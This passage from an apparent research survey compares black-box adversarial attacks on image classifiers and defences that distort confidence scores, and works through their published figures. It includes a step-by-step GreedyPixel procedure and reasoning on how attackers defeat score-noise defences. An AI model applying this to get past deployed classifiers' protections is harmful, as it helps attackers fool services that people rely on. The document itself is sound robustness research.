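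The average untargeted L2 norm of 2.622 is harder to explain. Putting the whole L1 budget of 20 on one superpixel of 894 pixels gives an L2 norm of only 1.16, even if all three channels change by the full amount, and sharing the budget among several such superpixels lowers it further. The higher average therefore suggests much smaller superpixels, weights that add up to more than 1, or frequent use of the second phase, which has an L2 budget of 20.

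Frequent use of the second phase would affect the comparison with Square Attack. Suppose 90% of SPARC's successes had a norm of 0.7 and the other 10% had a norm of 20. The average would be 2.63, close to the published figure, but only 89.6% of all images would count as successes under Square Attack's limit of 5, compared with 92.9% for Square Attack. These norms are invented, but the published average does not rule them out.

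### What a like-for-like test would fix

A fair test would run every attack on the same network and the same correctly classified images. For targeted attacks, it would also give each image the same target class in every attack, as Tran and colleagues did. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) likewise argue that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers' access and constraints match.

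Suya and colleagues show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They examined a published comparison in which ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which had no surrogates, needed 2,317. They then used the same four surrogates to try a transfer attack first, and ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed. This combination averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image.

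By the same reasoning, EigenBA's surrogate should be available to all the attacks or to none. The same goes for the photographs of the target class that SPARC uses in targeted attacks.

All attacks would also need the same noise limit, measured in the same norm, and an image would count as a success only if its noise stayed within that limit. To compare SPARC with Square Attack, one could set L2 ≤ 5 and repeat the test at smaller limits. Each attack would stop at the classifier's first error or when it reached a common query budget, which would include queries used for scoring.

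Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates level off, and including harder tests such as targeted attacks, small noise limits and adversarially trained models. Untargeted attacks on ordinary networks often have success rates too high to show which method is better. SPARC's reported success rate is 99.6% and SimBA's is 99.0%, a difference of six images in 1,000. Even if both attacks had been tested on the same network under the same limits, with separate random samples of 1,000 images each, the standard error of this 0.6-point difference would be about 0.4 percentage points.

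Attacks that make random choices also need several runs. Tran and colleagues ran BABIES-DCT 20 times on Inception-v3, and its success rate varied from 90.2% to 92.5%.

Suya and colleagues also recommend reporting how long an attack takes to run on the attacker's own computer. EigenBA saves queries by repeatedly analysing a large matrix of derivatives, a step that Zhou and colleagues describe as slow for large images. SPARC has to divide each image into superpixels, but it doesn't need this matrix.

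Much of the software for a shared test already exists. BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, includes 29 query-based attacks in a single program. MCG, which uses surrogates, was the best score-based attack in BlackboxBench's tests, but SPARC's comparison does not include it.

Finally, the test would save every adversarial image as a lossless 8-bit file, reload it and submit it to the classifier. The success rate and all the norms would come from these files. If the files were available, other researchers could check whether SPARC's targeted images still fool Inception-v3 after rounding.

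## Comparison with gradient-based and transfer attacks

SPARC's published figures come from too many different tests to show how it compares with its rivals. Superpixel Attack can be compared more reliably, and with a much stronger method: AutoAttack, a set of mainly gradient-based attacks. Oe and colleagues took all 19 of their networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers with a leaderboard. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists each network's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, at the same L∞ limit of 4/255 used for Superpixel Attack.

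### What AutoAttack measures

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth is Square Attack.

Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network classified 46 of the clean images correctly. The first version of PGD caused errors on 19 of these and the second on one of the remaining 27, reducing accuracy to 52%. Ordinary PGD had reduced it only to 58%, so using that attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

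Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the originally published robustness evaluations. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence, if these attacks lower the measured accuracy further.

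### How many of these errors does Superpixel Attack find?

Oe and colleagues count mistakes on clean images as successful attacks, but these can be subtracted using the clean accuracies on RobustBench. Swin-L, for example, misclassifies 21.08% of clean images. AutoAttack raises the error rate to 40.44%, so it causes errors on 19.36% of all images. Superpixel Attack raises it to 29.90% in 1,000 queries, so it causes errors on 8.82%, 46% as many as AutoAttack.

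The table gives the same calculation for seven of the networks. The last two columns show the errors that Superpixel Attack causes as a share of those that AutoAttack causes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Errors caused by AutoAttack | Errors caused by Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries | Share, 100 queries | Share, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch, ordinary) | 76.52% | 0.00% | 76.52% | 63.80% | 31% | 83% |
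| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 55.62% | 26.24% | 29.38% | 15.58% | 32% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 52.92% | 25.32% | 27.60% | 14.90% | 33% | 54% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti) | 72.34% | 41.78% | 30.56% | 12.00% | 20% | 39% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem (Singh) | 72.72% | 49.46% | 23.26% | 9.84% | 24% | 42% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem (Singh) | 77.00% | 57.70% | 19.30% | 7.64% | 20% | 40% |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 78.92% | 59.56% | 19.36% | 8.82% | 26% | 46% |

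Superpixel Attack had the highest success rate of the black-box attacks that Oe and colleagues tested. After 1,000 queries, however, it causes only 39% to 54% as many errors as AutoAttack across the 18 adversarially trained networks, with an average of 44%, and fewer than half as many on most of them. Testing XCiT-S12 with Superpixel Attack gives an accuracy of 60.3%, which is 18.6 percentage points too high.

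Raw success rates understate the benefit of more queries because they include mistakes on clean images. On Swin-L, the errors that the attack itself causes rise by 77% between 100 and 1,000 queries. Excluding the clean-image mistakes also widens the gaps between black-box attacks. On Swin-L, Superpixel Attack causes 46% as many errors as AutoAttack, while Parsimonious Attack, its best rival, causes 37% as many.

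Superpixel Attack is more reliable for ranking networks than for measuring their accuracy. The same three networks rank first and the same eight rank last, in the same order, under both Superpixel Attack and AutoAttack. Much of this agreement comes from clean accuracy, which a network's accuracy under attack can't exceed. But the ordinary ResNet-50 has the fourth-highest clean accuracy of the 19 networks and ranks last under both attacks.

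These shares may contain a sampling error. Oe and colleagues say they randomly sampled their 5,000 images according to RobustBench's settings, and RobustBench also uses 5,000. If the images are the same, the subtraction is exact apart from small fluctuations that Croce and colleagues attribute to software versions. If they are two separate samples, the 8.82% for Swin-L has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which makes the 46% share uncertain by four or five points, far too little to close the gap. The share also compares only the number of errors, so AutoAttack may have failed on some of the images where Superpixel Attack succeeded.

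### When gradients mislead

RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, produce random outputs, or run an optimisation loop for each image. Such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, an effect called gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before processing it. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.5201 has no effect because both round to 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Finite differences with a step of 0.0001, as in ZOO, also give zero. But raising the value by 0.05, to 0.57, changes the rounded value to 0.6 and may lower the margin loss. Square Attack would detect this because it always tests changes of the full permitted size. In other networks, the gradients are not zero but lead PGD to points where it gets stuck.

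Andriushchenko and colleagues show how misleading gradients can be, using a network for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network was trained to resist L∞ perturbations, but they tested it with L2 limits. They ran PGD from one or 100 random starting points and gave the black-box attacks 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

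| L2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 restarts | SignHunter | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, the network resists PGD with 100 restarts on 36.0% of images but resists Square Attack on only 2.4%. Its true robustness is therefore at most 2.4%, and a researcher who relied on PGD alone would overestimate it.

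SignHunter is also a black-box attack but did much worse than PGD, so being black-box is not enough to get this result. To stay within an L2 limit of 2.5, SignHunter changes each of the 784 pixels by the same amount, 2.5/√784 = 0.089. The network had been trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, so SignHunter tried only perturbations that the network had learned to resist. Square Attack can make much larger changes by concentrating them in a few places.

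With enough restarts, PGD can often overcome gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked four networks defended with Clean Logit Pairing or Logit Squeezing. The accuracy of one MNIST network was 62.4% after a single run of PGD, 6.1% after a single run of Square Attack, and 4.1% after PGD with 10,000 restarts. PGD with many restarts was better than Square Attack on three of the four networks, but it needed much more computation.

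Square Attack can also come close to the best gradient-based attacks on robust MNIST networks without obvious gradient masking. On one network, it reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best gradient-based result. On another, it reduced the lowest known accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to a million queries per image (50 runs of 20,000 each), and an MNIST image has only 784 values to change.

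The best attack with full access to a network is always at least as strong as the best black-box attack, because an attacker with full access can also submit queries. If Square Attack beats PGD, PGD has probably failed on that network. For this reason, AutoAttack includes Square Attack, and a black-box attack is a useful check on robustness measured with gradients.

### What a transfer attack costs

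A transfer attack saves queries, but it needs a surrogate model. The attacker can download one for ImageNet, but has to train one on labelled images if the target classifier has its own set of classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that comparisons of query counts don't account for this training.

The larger problem is that the surrogate may differ too much from the target. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested three recent transfer attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and a ConvNeXt surrogate throughout. The table also includes three attacks that combine this surrogate with up to 20,000 queries per image. Average query counts are in brackets.

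| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA (transfer only) | 8.0% (0) | 3.8% (0) | 36.6% (0) |
| OPS (transfer only) | 16.1% (0) | 6.4% (0) | 48.4% (0) |
| GAA (transfer only) | 19.5% (0) | 9.0% (0) | 47.6% (0) |
| SQBA (surrogate and queries) | 21.6% (15,538) | 9.6% (18,024) | 50.1% (9,846) |
| GFCS (surrogate and queries) | 42.2% (12,217) | 24.0% (15,769) | 71.5% (6,198) |
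| GreedyPixel (surrogate and queries) | 60.0% (13,152) | 37.8% (16,096) | 84.7% (6,662) |

Wang and colleagues found that DeCoWA succeeded on 94.9% of images against ResNet-50 when ResNet-50 was also the surrogate, but on 8.0% when the surrogate was ConvNeXt. The method can evidently find adversarial examples, but few of them transfer to a different model.

This test probably makes transfer attacks look weaker than they are, because the surrogate was adversarially trained and the targets were not. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks with the same kind of training. In their benchmark, the best of 98 pairs of transfer attacks combined SIA, which applies several transformations to each image, with an ensemble of surrogates. It succeeded on 78.5% of images, averaged over many targets.

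It is hard to predict whether a surrogate is similar enough to the target for adversarial examples to transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 combinations of surrogate and target for 12 networks, three each from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Adversarial examples transferred fairly well within every family, but transfer between families followed no simple rule. For example, those from ConvNeXt often misled Swin, even though ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer.

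Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the adversarial perturbations themselves. They model how each network's perturbations depend on the clean image, then calculate how far the models for two networks diverge. Attacks transferred more often when the divergence was small. But measuring it for a black-box target takes queries, which removes part of the advantage of a transfer attack.

Running the attack for longer on the surrogate does not always help. Most transfer attacks stopped improving after about 50 steps. Momentum-based attacks worked best with 10 steps and got worse with more, apparently because the accumulated gradients pushed the search in the wrong direction.

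### Irregular regions in transfer attacks

Some transfer attacks also use image regions, though not to save queries. Attacks based on feature importance try to suppress patterns that many networks use, rather than patterns specific to the surrogate. FIA, an early example, makes many copies of the image with random parts masked, computes gradients for each copy at an intermediate layer of the surrogate, and averages them. Features that matter in only a few copies mostly average out.

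In *SMP-Attack*, Yang, Liu and Ming (2025) replace the regular patches in this kind of attack with irregular ones of several sizes. Their attack also works in stages, first using features from the shallow layers and then those from the intermediate layers. They report that it transfers better than earlier attacks to both defended and undefended networks on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers.

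Yang and colleagues use masking similar to SPARC's, but they apply their masks to a surrogate model, so only time limits how many they can use.

Methods of this kind may depend on a large noise limit. Zheng and colleagues found that FIA and a related attack, NAA, were very effective at large limits but lost more of their effectiveness at small ones than other transfer attacks did. With an L∞ limit of 0.01, FIA and NAA failed to draw a network's attention away from a dam in a photograph, while an attack that only raised the classification loss caused an error. If SMP-Attack behaves the same way, a lead at a large limit may not hold at 4/255.

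### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker who has a surrogate and can query the target can combine the two. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the four best score-based attacks, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, all do this. Some start from an adversarial example for the surrogate, while others use the surrogate's gradients to decide which directions to test on the target. They then use the target's responses to correct for the surrogate's mistakes.

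The surrogate mainly saves queries and may not let the attack succeed with less noise. At a noise limit of 1/255, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 31% for both MCG and Square Attack, which has no surrogate, although they conclude that the four combined attacks beat the others at every noise limit.

GreedyPixel uses a surrogate model to attack one pixel at a time, an approach that region-based attacks were meant to replace.

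1. Compute the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate. For each pixel, add up the absolute derivatives for red, green and blue.
2. Sort the pixels by this sum, with the highest first.
3. For the next pixel, try all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, with one query to the target for each.
4. Keep the best combination if it lowers the target's margin loss. Otherwise, leave the pixel as it was.
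5. Stop when the target errs or the query budget has run out.

If the surrogate ranks a useless pixel too high, the attack wastes eight queries but does no harm, because it accepts a change only if the target's loss falls. Like Parsimonious Attack, it considers only changes of full size, +ε or −ε. Wang and colleagues support this choice with an analysis of 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, in which 70.43% of the changes were full size.

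GreedyPixel's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. It uses eight per pixel, so going through every pixel once takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176. With 20,000 queries, it can test only 2,500 pixels of the larger image, or 5%. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 60.0% of images with 20,000 queries, 89.2% with 50,000 and 99.9% with 400,000.

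Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but their tables do not include Square Attack, Parsimonious Attack or Superpixel Attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same perturbation limit of 4/255, Superpixel Attack caused the model to misclassify 83% of the images it had classified correctly, within 1,000 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% within 20,000 queries, even with a surrogate model. The two tests used different images, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

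Wang and colleagues argue that an attack on whole regions can miss the best perturbation even with unlimited queries, because region-wise perturbations are a subset of pixel-wise ones. That is true, but on large photographs the query budget usually runs out long before this limit matters, as it did in Ilyas and colleagues' test without tiles.

The case for attacking single pixels is much stronger on small images. Wang and colleagues ran GreedyPixel on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20,000 queries, enough to go through every pixel more than twice. It succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of images, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack. A score-based attack can come very close to AutoAttack, even on robust networks, if it can test every pixel. This suggests that Superpixel Attack's shortfall on ImageNet is due largely to its small budget and coarse regions rather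 than to its lack of gradients.

GreedyPixel's other advantage is that its noise is hard to see. Wang and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and is lower when the images are more similar. On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel scored 0.0002 and AutoAttack scored 0.0343. With 400,000 queries, GreedyPixel's score rose only to 0.0005, so the low score is not just due to failures on difficult images. In a 30-person study, viewers could not tell the attacked ImageNet photograph from the original in 49 of 50 cases for GreedyPixel, 43 for GFCS and 38 for AutoAttack.

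### Is the surrogate's ranking better than occlusion scores?

GreedyPixel and SPARC both rank parts of the image before changing them. SPARC can do this by hiding superpixels one at a time. Doing the same with single pixels would take 50,177 queries for a 224 × 224 image. GreedyPixel's ranking takes no queries, but it requires a surrogate model.

The two rankings also err for different reasons. An occlusion score is computed on the target, but it measures the effect of hiding a region. The surrogate's gradient measures the effect of small changes, which is closer to what the attack needs, but for a different network from the target.

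Wang and colleagues tested how much GreedyPixel's ranking contributes by replacing it with a random order. On ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of images with the random order and 60.0% with a ranking from a surrogate model, ConvNeXt. Rankings from two other surrogates gave 59.2% and 57.6%. A ranking from the target's own gradients gave 86.1%, so the ConvNeXt ranking provided about a sixth of that improvement over random order.

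Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, shows that the top of the surrogate's ranking can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues recomputed the ranking after every 100 pixels and started again from the top. The attack still succeeded on 97.4% of images when it used the target's own gradients. Its success rate fell from 100% to 40.0% with the surrogate's gradients, because it kept returning to pixels that mattered more to the surrogate than to the target.

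Ho and colleagues report no such test for SPARC. An attacker with a surrogate could also rank superpixels by summing the surrogate's derivatives within each one, which would save SPARC most of its queries. Wang and colleagues expect ranking by region to be less efficient because the attack has to process every pixel in a region. This objection applies to GreedyPixel, which tests pixels one at a time, but not to an attack that changes a whole superpixel with one query.

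### Score-based attacks inside a diffusion model

All the attacks above add noise of limited size to a photograph. An alternative is to let the image change freely as long as it still looks natural. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

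The attack first converts the photograph into the diffusion model's compressed representation and runs the last T denoising steps backwards, which adds noise. It then removes the noise one step at a time, and after each step a score-based attack adjusts the compressed image using up to Q queries to the target. The next denoising step tends to smooth these adjustments so that they look like part of a photograph. The score-based attack also adjusts the noisy starting point, so each image takes at most (T + 1) · Q queries. For example, with five steps and up to 100 queries per adjustment, the maximum would be 600.

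Chen and colleagues adapted six existing attacks for the adjustments, including Square Attack, SimBA and SignHunter. Their unguided version lowered the average accuracy of 11 ImageNet networks to 12.1% with 720 queries per image, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack based on a diffusion model. The new attack's images also looked more natural by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. They scored 59.6, and the transfer attack's images scored 72.0.

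The transfer attack made no queries, so this comparison mainly shows what 720 queries can add. The accuracy of 12.1% is also not comparable with results at 4/255, because the attack limits each adjustment in the compressed representation but not the final change in pixel values.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering the diffusion model itself. One version guides each step towards the class with the second-highest score, using one extra query per step. This lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on which of the six attacks made the adjustments. A second version searches for a small change to the text description that guides the diffusion model. With 60 queries per step for the adjustments, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. But the search uses about as many queries as the adjustments, so part of this gain may come from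 doubling the number of queries.

It is hard to decide what counts as an error in such attacks. If the diffusion model turns a bagel into something that looks like a pretzel, the classifier is right to call it one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that guidance towards another class can introduce that class's features. FID cannot rule this out because it compares whole sets of images, not whether each image still shows the same object. A norm limit is a cruder constraint for measuring robustness, but it is easier to verify.

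### The methods side by side

The success figures in the table come from different tests and illustrate each kind of attack. They do not form a ranking.

| Kind of attack | Access needed | Queries to the target | Example of success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (AutoAttack) | The whole model | Not limited | All images on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 | Gradient masking can mislead its gradient-based parts |
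| Score-based by region (Superpixel Attack) | Confidence scores | Up to 1,000 | 83% as many errors as AutoAttack on an ordinary ResNet-50, and 39% to 54% as many on adversarially trained networks | Misses many errors on robust networks |
| Transfer (DeCoWA, OPS, GAA) | A surrogate | None | 8.0% to 19.5% on ResNet-50 at 4/255, with an adversarially trained surrogate | Depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target |
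| Surrogate and queries (GreedyPixel) | A surrogate and confidence scores | Up to 20,000 | 60.0% on ResNet-50 at 4/255 | The number of queries grows with image size |
| Score-based with a diffusion model (Chen and colleagues) | Confidence scores and a diffusion model | 720 | Average accuracy of 12.1% on 11 networks, with no norm limit | May change what the image shows |

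## When confidence scores are altered or withheld

Most of the attacks described so far compare two scores from the target. Some, like Square Attack, use the difference to decide whether to keep a change, and others, like SPARC, use it to rank regions. A service can interfere with both kinds by distorting the scores it returns or by returning only the top label.

### How noise hides a small change

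Suppose a service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the margin the attacker sees, and changing one region lowers the true margin by 0.005. The attacker compares two noisy values, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.0283, nearly six times the true change. The attacker would then correctly conclude that the margin fell 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

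Averaging k answers for the same image divides the error by √k. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs

k = (1.645 × 0.0283 / 0.005)² ≈ 87

queries per image. The average for the current image can stay on file, but each new candidate takes 87 queries instead of one, so a budget of 1,000 covers only about ten candidates. Halving the true change would quadruple the number of queries.

An attacker who does not average scores can also get stuck when noise makes one score too low. Among 100 images with the same true margin, the lowest noisy margin will typically be about 0.05 below the true one. If the attack stores that value as the one to beat, a candidate whose true margin is 0.005 lower has only about a 1% chance of being accepted.

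This kind of noise does the most damage at the fine levels of a search, where changing one superpixel has less effect on the margin. In the earlier example of Superpixel Attack, flipping one superpixel lowered the margin by 0.094, which the attacker would almost always detect. If that effect were divided equally among four smaller superpixels, each comparison would be right about 80% of the time. With sixteen, it would be right about 58% of the time.

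The same is true of occlusion scores. A superpixel with a score of 0.60 stands out, but the ranking of many superpixels with scores near zero becomes almost random. Measuring 60 superpixels 87 times each would take 5,220 queries, far more than SPARC's average of 72.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies all of the network's raw class scores, or logits, by the same random number before converting them into confidences:

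z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b for each query.

Because m is positive, the order of the classes never changes, and the network keeps its accuracy. The ratio between any two confidences becomes

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

If an image has only two plausible classes, with scores of 0.60 and 0.40, the true margin is 0.20. The attacker sees a margin of 0.10 with m = 0.5, 0.77 with m = 5, and 0.97 with m = 10. Two queries on the same image can therefore return margins that differ by more than altering most regions could change the score.

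Dashtbani and colleagues tested several ranges for m, including 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider of these two, m exceeds 10 in 99% of queries, so the winning class nearly always gets a confidence close to 1 and the scores contain little more information than the label.

The calibration results support this reading. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it rose from 0.0268 to 0.0401 with the narrower range and to 0.0448 with the wider one. The network's accuracy is 95.53%, so if it always reported full confidence, its calibration error would be 0.0447, almost the same as with the wider range. The increase looks small only because this network is rarely wrong. The ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet classifies about 76.5% of clean images correctly, so full confidence would give it a calibration error of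 about 0.235.

The table shows success rates on that ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. NES and ZO-signSGD estimate gradients from random directions.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
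| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

With an L2 limit of 5, Square Attack's success rate fell further, from 98.5% to 12.3% with the wider range. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested BruSLe, a sparse attack. With changes limited to 0.2% of the pixels, its success rate fell from 100% to 37.3%.

Square Attack's remaining successes under the L∞ limit came early, after an average of 14 queries with the wider range. On CIFAR-10, raising the query budget from 1,000 to 5,000 left its success rate at 44.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues take such results as a sign of robustness rather than delay. A simpler explanation is that the attack finds some errors by luck with its first large changes, then has no usable score to guide it towards the others.

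They also tested an attacker who knows about the random scaling and averages the classifier's answers to repeated queries. On ResNet-18 with the narrower range, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of images without averaging, 55.5% with ten answers per candidate and 74.1% with 100. Averaging requires many more queries per candidate, but it restores much of the success rate that the attack lost to the defence.

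### Dashed Line Defense

Random answers invite averaging, so Fu and colleagues designed a defence that always gives the same answer for the same image. It changes the margin M between the two highest raw scores. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If b is the start of the interval that contains M, and s = M − b, it returns one of two values:

- upper value: b + hτ + (1 − h)s
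- lower value: b + hτ − hs

Narrow strips within each interval alternate between the two rules. As the true margin shrinks, the returned margin shrinks along the upper branch and grows along the lower one.

With the published settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each strip is 0.12 wide. The table shows an attacker who starts at a true margin of 2.00 and happens to find three better images in a row.

| True margin | Branch | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
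|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Upper | 3.20 | Starting point |
| 1.90 | Lower | 1.23 | Keep |
| 1.78 | Upper | 3.05 | Reject |
| 1.66 | Lower | 1.30 | Reject |

After the second image, every further improvement within the interval looks worse to the attacker. The attacker can leave the interval only with a change large enough to reach the next one, which here means crossing zero and causing an error.

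The label stays the same, and the returned margin never differs from the true one by more than τ. This bound is loose for a margin in raw scores. If only two classes matter, a true margin of 5.9 corresponds to a confidence of 99.7%, but the defence returns a margin of 0.03, or 51%. It changes a true margin of 0.1, or 52%, to 1.87, or 87%. Fu and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a user who relied on these confidences could rank a near-certain prediction below a doubtful one.

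They tested only Square Attack, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The adaptive column gives the result of the most successful of three searches modified to work against such defences.

| Network | No defence, ordinary search | Defended, ordinary search | Defended, best adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
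| RegNet-Y | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Most of the adaptive attack's failures are due to the search itself. On undefended networks, the same search succeeded on only 41.9%, 38.5% and 22.0% of images, respectively, and the defence lowers these rates by just three to five percentage points. A more efficient adaptive attack might therefore do much better.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the ordinary search for a randomised version of the defence. If each step changes the margin by less than e, the clean margin is at least τ, and the upper branch applies with probability p, the chance of success is at most

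p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋,

even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6 and p = 0.5, this is 0.05% if e is 0.5, but 25% if e is 2. The guarantee is therefore weak against attacks that can change the margin a lot in one step, which is what large regions are for.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also use a deterministic defence, but they aim it at the direction of the attacker's search. Let f be the true margin and f̃ the margin computed from the altered scores ỹ. For each image, the defence looks for scores that minimise

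⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩, subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ,

where y is the original list of confidences. The inner product is negative if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so an attacker who lowers f̃ would then tend to raise f. Solving this exactly is impractical. The defence instead computes how the raw scores depend on the pixels, derives a misleading direction from that, and chooses scores that imply a similar direction.

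This defence requires access to the network's derivatives, whereas the other two need only its outputs. It adds about 15% to the running time. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling them to add up to 1.

If the adjustment changes the winning class, a final correction restores it, so accuracy stays the same. Javeri and colleagues measured how far the scores moved but did not report calibration error. The average L1 distance on ImageNet was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. A distance of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 0.29 of confidence from one class to another, for example from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.61 and 0.34. The average also exceeds the limit of ξ = 0.5, probably because the rescaling and the label correction come after the optimisation.

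The table gives success rates for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Norm | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | L2 | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| Bandits | L∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack | L2 | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack | L∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | L∞ | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| BruSLe | L0 | 79.8% | 38.6% |

On ImageNet, the defence reduced Square Attack's L∞ success rate on ViT-B/16 from 97.9% to 33.8%. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), an older defence that reshapes the scores, reduced it to 26.7% in the same test.

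Javeri and colleagues attribute the effect to the angle between the two gradients. For a very small step in a random direction, the attacker misjudges the step with a probability of at least the angle divided by 180°. The angle averaged about 25° to 28° over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, which gives an error rate of roughly 15%. That should slow a search, but it seems too low to explain a fall from 99.4% to 30.7%. Square Attack also takes large steps, which the small-step argument does not cover. Another possible cause is that the defence solves a separate problem for every image, so the returned margin may jump between similar images.

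Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of images with gradient confusion, 36.2% with Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% with AAA. They treat 30.1% as the worst case for gradient confusion, their own defence, but the ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against it, so both adaptive versions were weaker than the original. One of them averages the outputs of repeated queries, which wastes queries when the outputs never vary.

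### What this implies for superpixels and occlusion

None of these tests included an attack that uses superpixels or hides parts of the image. The results are still relevant because Square Attack, Bandits and SignHunter change regions of the image, but what follows is inference from how the defences work.

Superpixel Attack accepts or rejects each flip by the same rule as Square Attack, so all three defences should mislead it. Its first flips, which cover a quarter of the image, are the most likely to succeed despite the defences. Dashed Line Defense keeps each returned margin within the interval of the true one, so a flip that moves the margin into a lower interval still looks like an improvement. Flips at the finer levels, with 64 and 256 superpixels, would probably gain little.

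Occlusion scores look especially vulnerable to Random Logit Scaling. Suppose the clean image has a score of 0.90, and hiding a superpixel lowers it to 0.70, with the rest going to one rival class in both cases. The true occlusion score is 0.20. If m is 1 for the clean image and 4 for the altered one, the defense returns 0.97 for the altered image, and the superpixel appears to count against the class. With the wider range, both scores would usually be close to 1 unless hiding the superpixel changed the label, which a small superpixel seldom does. Most occlusion scores would then be near zero, leaving SPARC with almost no ranking of the superpixels.

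Averaging over random masks, as RISE does, is less affected by mild noise. If the score already varies by 0.3 from mask to mask, added noise of 0.02 makes little difference. But averaging cannot recover the differences between scores that the defence has flattened to 1.

Saliency Attack would keep its mask, which takes no queries, but its ranking of blocks would suffer like any other comparison of scores.

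### Finding sensitive regions from labels alone

If the service returns only the label, an attacker can still measure something continuous, namely how far the image must move in a given direction before the label changes. For noise d, this distance is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier gets x + r · d/‖d‖₂ wrong.

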